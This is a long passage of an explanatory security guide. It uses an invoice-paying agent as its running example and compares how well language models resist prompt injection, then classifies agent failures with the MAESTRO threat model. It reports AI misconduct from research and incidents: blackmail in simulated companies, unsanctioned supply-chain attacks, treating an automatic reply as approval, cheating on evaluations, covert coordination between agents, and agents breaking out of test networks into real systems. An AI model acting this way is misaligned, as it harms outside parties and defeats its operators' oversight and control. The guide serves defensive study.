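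Limits on what the agent may do, such as the harness's checks against the supplier record and the purchase order, work even when nobody finds the backdoor. A backdoored model could still approve an invoice for goods that never arrived, so the harness should also require a delivery record. It should log every tool call separately from the model's own account of its work.

The server that runs the model needs its own limits in case the model files contain malicious code. It should hold no bank credentials, have no internet access, and accept connections only from the harness. The operator can also load a new model on an isolated test machine first, though code set to run a month later would pass that test.

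## How much of an agent's security depends on which model it runs?

An agent can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with its model and the provider serves exactly the model requested. The model may be misled by an untrusted document or take an action nobody asked for. Researchers test how much the choice of model matters by changing only the model and keeping the harness, tools and prompts fixed.

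### Why a model may obey an invoice

A database can keep commands separate from data. The programmer writes the command in advance, and a customer's form input goes into a slot that the database never reads as a command. A language model has no such slot. The harness joins the operator's instructions, the invoice text and the tool results into one context, and the model reads all of it the same way. Labels mark the source of each part, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority, but no code enforces that priority.

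Some instructions in a document are also legitimate. An invoice normally contains instructions to pay an amount into a given account by a due date, and the agent should largely follow them. A line announcing new bank details looks much the same whether the supplier or a fraudster wrote it. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models are useful because they follow plain-language instructions, so the weakness is an insecure feature rather than a patchable bug.

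In their notation, the model $m$ receives the context $C_t$ at step $t$. An attacker who controls part of it can insert text $a$, which produces a poisoned context $C_t^p(a)$. The attacker has exploited the model if

$$m(C_t^p(a)) \neq m(C_t).$$

This is too broad if taken literally, because a model's output also varies by chance. Bazinska and colleagues instead score each test output from 0 to 1 for how close it comes to the attacker's goal.

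The model's error becomes an action when the harness runs the tool call. A payment call triggered by a fraudster's text has the same format as a genuine one, so the harness handles both the same way. The invoice appears as paid in the model's next context, so the model is unlikely to check it again.

In a direct attack, the adversary talks to the agent as its user. In an indirect attack, the adversary puts the attack text in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. The invoice agent mostly faces indirect attacks.

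### Three large comparisons

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition held in spring 2025 and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several model developers. Almost 2,000 people, who didn't know which model was which, made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario.

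Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions taken through tools, at 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. These rates depend heavily on whether sessions or attempts are counted. Overall, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions but about 3.4% of attempts, presumably because people often tried several times in one session.

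Bazinska and colleagues took a different approach and tested single model calls instead of whole agents. They built ten example agents, each with three levels of defence: a short system prompt, a longer one, and the short one with the same model also acting as a judge. In an online game, 947 recruits produced 194,331 different attacks on these agents, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers kept the 210 strongest and ran them against 34 models. A model's vulnerability score is the average

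$$V(m) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{s=1}^{30}\;\frac{1}{21}\sum_{a=1}^{21}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} u_k(a,s),$$

where $u_k(a,s)$ is the score of attack $a$ in situation $s$ on the $k$-th of five repetitions. Each model therefore produced 3,150 scored outputs. A score of 0 means that every attack failed completely. The strength of the attacks matters a great deal: the 210 chosen ones averaged 0.56 across models and defence levels, while those in the weaker set released to the public averaged 0.18.

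The third comparison covers only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a successful attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. This requirement is relevant to the invoice agent because the staff who use it probably read its daily summary more often than its tool calls.

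Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. Agents that call tools, like the invoice agent, were the most vulnerable at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often with a single message. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies' models were tested, but the attackers saw only anonymous names for the models.

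Newer models have since replaced most of the 13. The competition has run several more rounds, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model.

### Do larger or newer models resist better?

The three studies agree only in part.

| Study | Larger models | More capable or newer models | Reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Little link | Little link | Mixed results |
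| Bazinska and colleagues | No clear benefit without reasoning, a modest one with it | Usually better, with exceptions | Usually better, but worse for the smallest models |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Not tested separately | Weak link, possibly chance | Better in the one model compared |

Some models are much less secure than their general ability would suggest. The two most capable models in Bazinska and colleagues' benchmark ranked 8th and 14th for security. In the later competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more for security than general ability does.

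Even the ranking within a family is uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model in its series, was the most secure model in Bazinska and colleagues' benchmark. In the competition it was the weakest of the three Claude 4.5 models, at 1.3%, though still better than most models from other developers. An operator could reasonably use these results to choose a family, but it needs its own tests to choose a model within that family.

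Newer model versions seem to resist known attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks written against the older model made up at most about a seventh of the set, too few to explain the whole gap. *INFUSE* and *ToolHazard* found similar improvements between versions.

Nobody had adapted these attacks to the newer model. Bazinska and colleagues' attacks have the same limitation, since players wrote them against seven models that did not include the ones that eventually performed best. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) shows that adapting attacks can make a large difference. A standard fixed attack had a success rate of 0% against most of its targets, but an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded even against recent models it had never practised on, including GPT-6 Luna.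 A low attack success rate on a fixed test is therefore good evidence that a model resists existing attacks, but only weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

### Attacks that work on several models

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was written for. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, the share of attacks that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model.

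Attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same pattern and also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

Some attacks need hardly any adapting. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think such attacks exploit something common to how developers train models to follow instructions.

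A second model that checks the first is therefore likely to share some of its vulnerabilities to attack, as well as its ordinary errors. The checker will still stop many attacks, but if the figures above apply here, an attack that succeeds against the most resistant model will also succeed against the checker about half the time or more. The exact share is uncertain because the sample contains only 44 attacks.

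### How repeated attempts change the risk

If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for the chance of catching a substituted model.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |

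The better model delays an attacker who can keep trying, but by this calculation not for long. In the competition, successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

The formula overstates the risk for some agents. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 7 scenarios would have survived unbroken, but 24 did. Part of the difference may be that people didn't spread their attempts evenly, but some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others. The attack success rate for an invoice agent could be well above or well below its model's average.

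The formula underestimates the risk from an attacker who has already found an attack that works. Successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when repeated. A fraudster could therefore test attacks on their own account, where the operator wouldn't see them, and then send a single invoice with an even chance of success.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* tested models against a selection of its best attacks. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios with ten attempts.

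### When nobody is attacking

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that lists of attack types miss a whole class of threat, in which the agent acts against its operator's intentions because of its model's training. It calls this the "agentic insider threat", by analogy with a trusted employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals. It also claims that no test before deployment can detect the threat, but this follows only from defining the threat as one in which the agent behaves well under test. Tests before release do catch some misconduct, as AISI's results below show, but they can't establish that they have caught all of it.

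The mildest form of unprompted harm is an invented fact that the agent then acts on, such as the expense agent's invented policy rule. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes another example. In a simulated test, the model claimed in its reasoning that a file's fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it actually had the required 64. The mistake mattered because the model sometimes cited signs of a simulation as its reason for going beyond what the test allowed.

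A model may also appear to solve a hard task when it has actually exploited the task or its environment. AISI calls this cheating and looked for it in its evaluations of hacking ability. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it, so choosing another model is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. Asking the models about it did not reliably reveal it, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

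An invoice agent could do something similar without any outside influence. If its prompt includes an instruction to empty the queue by five o'clock, it could meet the deadline by marking the difficult invoices as duplicates. The dashboard would show an empty queue, and the problem might go unnoticed until unpaid suppliers called.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on more serious misconduct. According to *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), 16 models from several developers were given harmless goals in imaginary companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. In one scenario, described by The Decoder, the model learned from the company's emails that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

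Fortune (2025) reports how often five of the models resorted to blackmail: in 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

The 96% figure is not an estimate of how often a working agent will blackmail anybody, because the researchers arranged the scenario to make blackmail likely. They gave the model the threat and the means of blackmail in quick succession, and discouraged it from discussing the threat with its human colleagues. Few real inboxes look like that. Another scenario, in which the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, was deliberately extreme. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real use, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints.

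The objection applies less to the comparison between models, because all of them faced the same artificial situation. All five usually resorted to blackmail, even though different companies had trained them, so the choice among them would have made little difference in that situation.

A year later, there was at least one real incident. Anthropic (2026) describes how an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular plotting library, to make him change his mind after he rejected its code contribution. One case doesn't show how common such conduct is, but it makes it harder to argue that coercion occurs only in contrived experiments. Anthropic's follow-up research covers newer models from six developers, again in simulations designed to bring out misconduct.

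### Supply-chain attacks that nobody requested

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target uses. In the work by Souly and colleagues mentioned above, AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had carried out such attacks in simulation without being asked to.

AISI generated 100 scenarios in which the model had to solve a difficult hacking challenge. The instructions listed which parts of a private network were in scope. In each scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the reply to every tool call, so no real systems were at risk. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. It switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block harmful hacking requests, to see what the model itself would do. The classifiers would probably have blocked much of the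 behaviour.

In the worst runs, the model created false identities, misled an open-source project's maintainers and tried to get malicious code into the project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. These rates include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

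The main doubt is whether Astra behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Its reasoning mentioned this possibility more often than the older models' reasoning did, which may explain part of the increase. Souly and colleagues still consider the results worrying because Astra often attacked while unsure whether its targets were real, and in some runs it attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real.

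For an operator, the effect of a clearer instruction is more useful to know than the headline figure. The team took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope and told it, in one sentence added to the instructions, that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for approval of a specific action in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The harness always sent the same automatic reply, which told Astra to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. An operator whose harness sends automatic replies should make sure that none of them could be mistaken for approval.

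The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra, however, reports that in the company's own tests the model is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct.

Both findings could be true, because a model can behave better on ordinary tasks but worse when it is stuck. Most of OpenAI's tasks were presumably ordinary programming, while AISI looked for misbehaviour in situations where the permitted routes had already failed. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and it acknowledges that its results are harder to interpret if the model can detect that it is being tested. Neither test involved paying invoices, so the results don't show an operator which of the two models is safer for that job.

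A real incident also suggests that models differ. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in its own July 2026 incident to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### A better model or a tighter harness?

One response is to choose the most resistant model and press developers to train better ones. The other is to assume that any model will sometimes fail and to limit what the harness lets it do.

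The case for better models is that models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Replacing the weakest model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition with the strongest would have prevented about 94% of successful attacks at the same number of attempts. Since models of similar general ability differ so much, training evidently has an effect. But *Climbing the Hill* tested SecOPD, a training method designed to resist attackers who adapt, and found that attacks still got through.

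The strongest evidence that an agent's security depends on its harness comes from tests that vary the model while keeping the defence fixed. *SecureGARD* (2026) tested five models with the same defence, which controls the agent's tool calls from outside the model. No attack succeeded against any of the five on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with injected instructions, so the choice of model had no visible effect on security with this defence. It did affect how useful the agent was, as the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%.

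That result needs some discounting because the researchers were testing their own defence, and because fixed attacks like those in AgentDojo are a weak test. Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt have easily beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

Bazinska and colleagues found that largely the same models ranked best and worst at all three levels of defence they tested. They conclude that an operator can choose a model without considering which defence will be used with it. This probably holds for the defences they tried, which all depended on the model itself. Two were system prompts, and the third used the same model as a judge. The conclusion may not hold for a defence written in ordinary code, which doesn't get worse when the model does.

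However, code has its own flaws, and attackers can combine them with the model's. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers found two conventional security holes that at first seemed impossible to exploit because other protections blocked them. Combining the holes with an attack that hijacked the model worked about half the time. This could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

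A calculation shows why an operator would want both. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 malicious invoices, the two models fail at the rates from the competition, and a harness check stops an assumed 95% of the wrong payments.

| | No check | Check stops 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Model that fails 8.5% of the time | 85 wrong payments | About 4 |
| Model that fails 0.5% of the time | 5 wrong payments | 0.25, or one in every 4,000 invoices |

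In this example, the check alone helps about as much as the better model alone. The bottom right figure is optimistic because it relies on the check working equally well on every attack. The invoices that fool the better model may be the most plausible ones, and so the most likely to pass the check.

The harness is usually the better place for an operator to start, because its checks keep working when the provider changes the model. They also cover misreadings and conduct that no attacker caused. In AISI's test, for example, an agent without internet access could not have contacted anyone outside the network, whatever it had concluded about its scope. Souly and colleagues also call for isolation and monitoring as well as better-behaved models.

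Isolation may become harder to maintain as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models' safeguards were off and no human defenders were watching, so this doesn't show that they could escape from a well-run production system. But a more capable model can do more damage if it leaves its scope, so an operator that upgrades for better performance should check that the harness's limits are still strong enough.

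Testing is beginning to cover whole agents. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan, the company that runs the competitions, has also organised a three-week bug bounty against commercial agents, including their harnesses. An operator would learn more from such results than from a ranking of models alone, provided that the agents tested resemble its own.

Model choice matters most where the harness cannot check the output against anything, as with a new supplier's account number. Unless someone calls the supplier to confirm the number, the operator has to rely on the model's resistance to a well-written forgery.

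## How do analysts decide whether a failure belongs to the model layer?

When an agent pays the wrong account, somebody has to decide whether to change the model, the harness or something else. In a layered threat model, that decision often starts with assigning the failure to a layer. Analysts who use MAESTRO assign layers in different ways, and they often disagree about what belongs at layer 1, the model.

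### The same threat at different layers

The Cloud Security Alliance puts prompt injection at layer 3 (agent frameworks) and provider outages at layer 4 (infrastructure) in its worked example of an agent built on OpenAI's Responses API. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) applies MAESTRO to web-browsing agents and puts prompt injection at layer 1. Bishop Fox puts it at layer 7 because the hidden instruction in its flight-booking example comes from an airline's website.

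| Analysis | Prompt injection | Outage or overload |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| Mudryi and colleagues | Layer 1 | Layer 4 |
| Bishop Fox | Layer 7 | Layer 1 |

Prompt injection can defensibly be placed in layer 1, 3 or 7. An outsider writes the injected text (layer 7), the attack works because the model follows that text (layer 1), and the harm occurs when the framework runs the resulting tool call (layer 3).

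Some analyses are also internally inconsistent. The Cloud Security Alliance's example lists crafted prompts that bypass a model's safeguards at layer 1 and prompt injection at layer 3, although in both cases the attacker sends text to the same model. It attributes the layer-3 threat to a weakness in the model itself, which usually treats a user's instructions as equal to the developer's. Bishop Fox puts a booking agent's excessive permissions at layer 6 in its list of layers, but puts the same agent's excessive permissions at layer 4 a few paragraphs later.

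### What the layer number changes

The layer number assigned to a failure influences who has to fix it. For crafted prompts at layer 1, the Cloud Security Alliance's first remedy is adversarial training, which it describes as OpenAI's responsibility, though it adds several measures for the customer. For prompt injection at layer 3, the customer can apply all four remedies: filter the input, keep instructions separate from user text, word the instructions more firmly and check the output. For outages, OpenAI has to do most of the work, and the customer can do little more than prepare.

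But a failure's layer number doesn't determine who has to fix it. In Bishop Fox's example, the shortage of computing capacity is a layer-1 threat, yet the company that runs the agent has to fix it because it sized the system for development rather than production. The playbook's introduction, MAESTRO's *Overview*, warns that responsibility for an agent's harmful decision spreads across the model provider, framework developer, tool author, deployer and user.

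The layer number also affects what people test, so three teams could truthfully report that they had tested for prompt injection after running very different tests. A team that files prompt injection under layer 1 would probably send the model hundreds of invoices with hidden instructions and compare several models. A team that files it under layer 3 can leave the model out, hand the harness a forged payment call and see whether the harness blocks it. This test takes minutes and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't show how often the model will be fooled. A team that files it under layer 7 would look at what a supplier can send and by which routes.

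### Three rules and one wrong payment

Suppose a fraudster emails a PDF invoice in a real supplier's name. The PDF contains hidden text stating that the supplier has changed banks. The model calls the payment tool with the false account number, and the harness checks the amount but not the account. Three weeks later the real supplier asks to be paid.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Result | Reason |
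|---|---|---|
| Where the fault originates | Layer 7 | An outsider wrote the false instruction |
| Where it shows | Layer 7 | The supplier complains |
| Where the operator can control it | Layer 3 | The harness could have compared the account number with the supplier's record |

The origin is the most useful of these for learning why failures happen, but analysts can trace it back to different points. One might stop at the fraudster, and another at the training that left the model willing to obey strangers' documents, which would make this a layer-1 failure. Analysts can more easily agree on where the fault shows, but most harm from agents shows outside the system, so this rule would assign nearly every failure to layer 7.

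Classifying failures by control gives someone a task, but it can also hide a deteriorating model. If the provider's next version accepts twice as many fraudulent invoices and the harness stops them all, a report sorted by control would show only that the harness is working well.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific rule. It uses MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and assigns a threat to layer 1 only when it depends on the model's behaviour. AP2 records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. The signature protects a mandate after signing, but not the product listings and messages that shaped it beforehand. Poisoning the agent's context before the user signs is a layer-1 threat, because it works through the model's response to the poisoned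 text. Changing a tool's description is assigned to layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on what the attacker altered.

By this rule, the wrong payment belongs to layer 1, since it happened only because the model obeyed the hidden text. If the fraudster had instead put a false number in the supplier's record and the model had copied it correctly, the failure would belong to layer 2, the agent's data, because any competent model would have done the same. The two payments would look identical on a bank statement, but the failures would need different fixes.

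The rule is incomplete because "only when" makes dependence on the model necessary for layer 1 but not sufficient. A false tool description usually works by misleading the model too, but Aviv and colleagues put their example at layer 7 because the attacker changed the tool's metadata. Their method therefore combines two tests, whether the model's behaviour matters and which object the attacker altered. An analyst who used only the first test could assign the threat to a different layer.

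Aviv and colleagues also assign layers 4 and 6 to a payment processor that runs ordinary software. If a language model handles the processor's communication, they add layers 1, 2, 3 and 7.

An operator can test whether a failure depends on the model by replaying it. Using a simulated bank, the operator runs the fraudulent invoice ten times each on the current model and another model. If one model pays the fraudster nine times and the other once, the failure clearly depends on the model. If both pay every time, the result is harder to interpret, because models share weaknesses. The operator can then rerun the invoice without the hidden text. If the payments become correct, the text was misleading both models. If they don't, the fault is probably in the data or the code.

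The MAESTRO playbook instead assigns one threat to several layers. It maps misinformation to layer 1 for detecting invented facts, layer 5 for monitoring outputs and layer 7 for the spread of falsehoods between agents. This is more accurate than choosing a single layer, but a threat that belongs to three teams may end up with no one working on it. It seems better to record the cause and the control separately and name an owner for the control. For the wrong payment, the entry would be "Depends on the model: yes. Control: account check in the harness. Owner: payments team."

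### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where refusals by commercial models hindered the defenders. Huang (2026) examined both cases layer by layer in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, which was also a test of his own method.

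OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had reduced their refusals to measure what they could do. The test network was closed except for one proxy that fetched software packages. The agents found eight flaws in the proxy, reached a machine with internet access and from there got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

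Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and on 30 July reported three incidents. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured container had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew. In one run Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and read a production database. In another it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside machines in about an hour. In the third it scanned about 9,000 computers for a target that didn't exist and broke into a real application.

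Huang finds that both cases involved all seven layers, but he attributes OpenAI's to a failure of alignment and Anthropic's to a failure of operations. OpenAI's agents understood their situation and pursued a score instead of the intended task, while Anthropic's had been told there was no way out when the network allowed one. He warns that a company could spend money on the wrong repair, since alignment research won't correct a container's settings and patching a proxy won't stop a model from looking for another way out.

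Applying the rules from the invoice example shows how much this contrast depends on the choice of rule.

| Rule | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault originates | Layer 1: pursuit of a score | Layer 4: a misconfigured container |
| Where it shows | Layer 7: Hugging Face | Layer 7: three outside organisations |
| Where the operator can control it | Mainly layer 4: network isolation | Mainly layer 4: network isolation |
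| Whether it depends on the model | Yes | At least partly |

Only their origin clearly separates the Anthropic incidents from the OpenAI chain. Huang's recommendations support this. He writes at the start that the fixes for the two barely overlap, but later estimates that the two cheapest controls would have stopped every Anthropic incident and most of the OpenAI chain. His estimate for OpenAI may be optimistic, because his first recommendation is to block outgoing connections by default, and OpenAI's network was already closed except for the proxy that the agents broke.

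Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the facts largely support it, because the agents would probably not have reached anybody if the connection had been closed. Huang accepts the assessment for Anthropic but thinks it would be dangerously wrong if applied to OpenAI.

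The models' behaviour complicates the case. According to Huang, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed signs of a real network but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped. Huang calls the model's part in these incidents "mistaken", which describes Mythos 5 well but not Opus 4.7. The open connection explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why one stopped and another continued. Part of the failure therefore belongs to layer 1 under Aviv and colleagues' rule. The agents were doing different tasks, so the differences in their behaviour are weaker evidence about the models than a controlled comparison would be.

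METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its findings on the OpenAI incident on 26 August, about two weeks after Huang's analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Huang wrote that the agents were looking for the benchmark's answer key, but METR judged that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked.

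Both accounts are consistent with a failure of goal pursuit. METR's gives a larger role to the scoring system, which belongs to layer 5, and to cooperation among agents, which belongs to layer 7. Huang's short formula for the OpenAI case omits both. It lists layer 4 as exploited, layer 1 as misaligned and layer 6 as removed. An operator using only the formula might overlook the agents' shared message board when planning repairs.

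"Removed" refers to safeguards. Huang accepts the companies' reason for reducing them, but objects that the companies also had no monitoring that could stop a run. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and Anthropic found incidents from April only when it searched its records in late July.

Huang's most useful finding is that two faults that looked minor on their own together left the model to infer whether its targets were real. One was a wrong infrastructure setting and the other was an inaccurate sentence in the prompt, so checking only one layer would have missed the other fault. "A prompt is a claim, not a control," he writes. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a prompt that describes the bank connection as a test system when it is live. Huang recommends generating both the prompt's description and the network rules from one file so that they stay consistent.

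Even here, the layer assigned to prompts varies. Huang puts this prompt at layer 5 because it was part of an evaluation, but he puts prompts at layer 2 in his Responses API example. Mudryi and colleagues put prompt templates at layer 3.

### From a web page to a stolen password

Mudryi and colleagues describe an attack chain that passes through every layer. A malicious string enters a browsing agent from a web page or another agent (layer 2 or 7) and overrides the model's instructions (layer 1). The framework turns the model's output into tool calls (layer 3), which run in a browser on the operator's servers and may exploit weaknesses there (layer 4). False or excessive log entries hide what happened (layer 5), while the attacker takes cookies or keys (layer 6). The agent then passes false information or tasks to other agents (layer 7), and the chain can start again.

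That full chain is hypothetical, but a shorter one was demonstrated on Browser Use, a popular open-source browsing agent. To protect passwords, Browser Use gave the model only placeholders and filled in the real values when it carried out the model's actions. A malicious page got the model to submit the placeholders to the attacker's site, and Browser Use replaced them with the user's login details.

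The model never saw the password, so a layer-1 reviewer could conclude that the secret was safe. The replacement code did what its developers intended, so a layer-3 reviewer could pass it too. The same risk applies to the invoice agent if its harness shows the model "account A" in place of a bank account number. The harness should fill in the real number only in a payment instruction to the bank, never in an email or web form.

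Mudryi and colleagues also found a flaw in the check meant to keep the agent on approved websites. Combined with prompt injection, the flaw could help an attacker take over the agent completely. The developers fixed it in version 0.1.45. The layers overlap in this case because the researchers list approved-site rules under layer 6, but the faulty code was in the browser tool, which an analyst could easily put at layer 3.

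### Criticisms of layered models, and the replies

The most obvious criticism is that the layers overlap. If competent analysts can put the same threat at layer 1, 3 or 7, then counts of "layer-1 threats" from different reports aren't comparable, and two teams may each assume that the other owns the problem. Bishop Fox replies that a good threat model improves the system, regardless of how closely it follows a framework. That is fair when one team does both the analysis and the repairs, but less convincing when the operator, a gateway and a provider have to divide the work.

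A second criticism is that lists organised by layer miss faults between layers. MAESTRO addresses this with a cross-layer step, which typically yields the most valuable findings, according to the MAESTRO playbook. The step takes a lot of work because seven layers form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Spending ten minutes on each pair alone would take three and a half hours, whereas the playbook offers newcomers a 30-minute version of the whole exercise. Leath and Huang report that many teams already have agents in production without a corresponding threat model, so these teams may well choose the short version.

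Worked examples are of limited help because they can omit important threats. The Cloud Security Alliance's example lists 18 cross-layer threats, each assigned to at most three layers. It includes a poisoned data store that misleads the model and a stolen key that exposes data, but not a prompt that contradicts the network's real settings, which is the combination that mattered at Anthropic. An analyst would probably find more threats by starting from an incident or an asset, such as the bank credential, and tracing every route to it than by working through pairs of layers.

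Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt make a third criticism, that some failures have no proper entry at all. Several of their additions are difficult to assign to a layer:

- **Reasoning collapse.** A planning agent passes on a vague goal, and the agent that receives it attempts actions that make no sense.
- **Metric overfitting.** Agents learn to satisfy the evaluation without doing the task.
- **Unsafe delegation.** A checking agent inherits permission to act, although its job is only to check.
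- **Context distortion.** A security filter rewrites a message and removes something the next agent needed.

In the last case, a control causes the failure. Suppose a filter that removes instruction-like sentences from incoming invoices deletes "pay in three instalments". The model then pays the full amount at once, which is correct for the text it received. By the dependence rule, this isn't a layer-1 failure, although anybody reading the payment log would suspect the model first.

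Their claim that MAESTRO's layers don't address the gaming of metrics is slightly too strong, because Huang's original list for layer 5 includes adversaries who manipulate evaluation metrics in favour of their own agents. But the list has no entry for an agent that games its own test without an adversary, which is close to what happened in the OpenAI incident 11 months after they published. They had also warned about agents that develop covert ways to coordinate, which resembles what METR found on the message board.

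Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also suggest tests that don't depend on identifying the right layer. One is chaos engineering, in which the team deliberately introduces faults such as delayed or corrupted messages and checks whether the rest of the system copes. For the invoice agent, the team could feed the harness a wrong account number, a late reply or an empty supplier record. If the agent still pays, the team has found a fault between components without first having to assign it to a layer.

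The other reply is to use MAESTRO together with STRIDE. Bishop Fox recommends STRIDE alone for an agent that only looks up internal records, because replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats. This reasoning is close to Aviv and colleagues' test for layer 1. Once the agent makes its own decisions and calls outside services, Bishop Fox adds MAESTRO's layers. For a system with many users and outside companies, it combines the two and also marks the actors and trust boundaries.

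Combining layers with STRIDE can help when the layer is uncertain. In Bishop Fox's analysis, the booking agent's write access to the approvals database could belong to layer 4 or layer 6, but in STRIDE the threat is tampering either way, and the remedy is to remove the access. STRIDE is also hard to apply to agents, because one agent can act as a process, a data store, a data flow and a user at the same time.

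Bishop Fox supports the joint method with one worked example, which doesn't show that analysts who use both methods find more threats or agree more often. Aviv and colleagues asked eight experts to rate threats independently, but for severity, not layer. A company can test agreement on layers itself by giving two analysts the same 20 past failures and comparing their labels. If they disagree on half of them, the company should clarify its rule for choosing a layer before it uses the labels to assign work.

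## How are model-layer risks scored and turned into controls?

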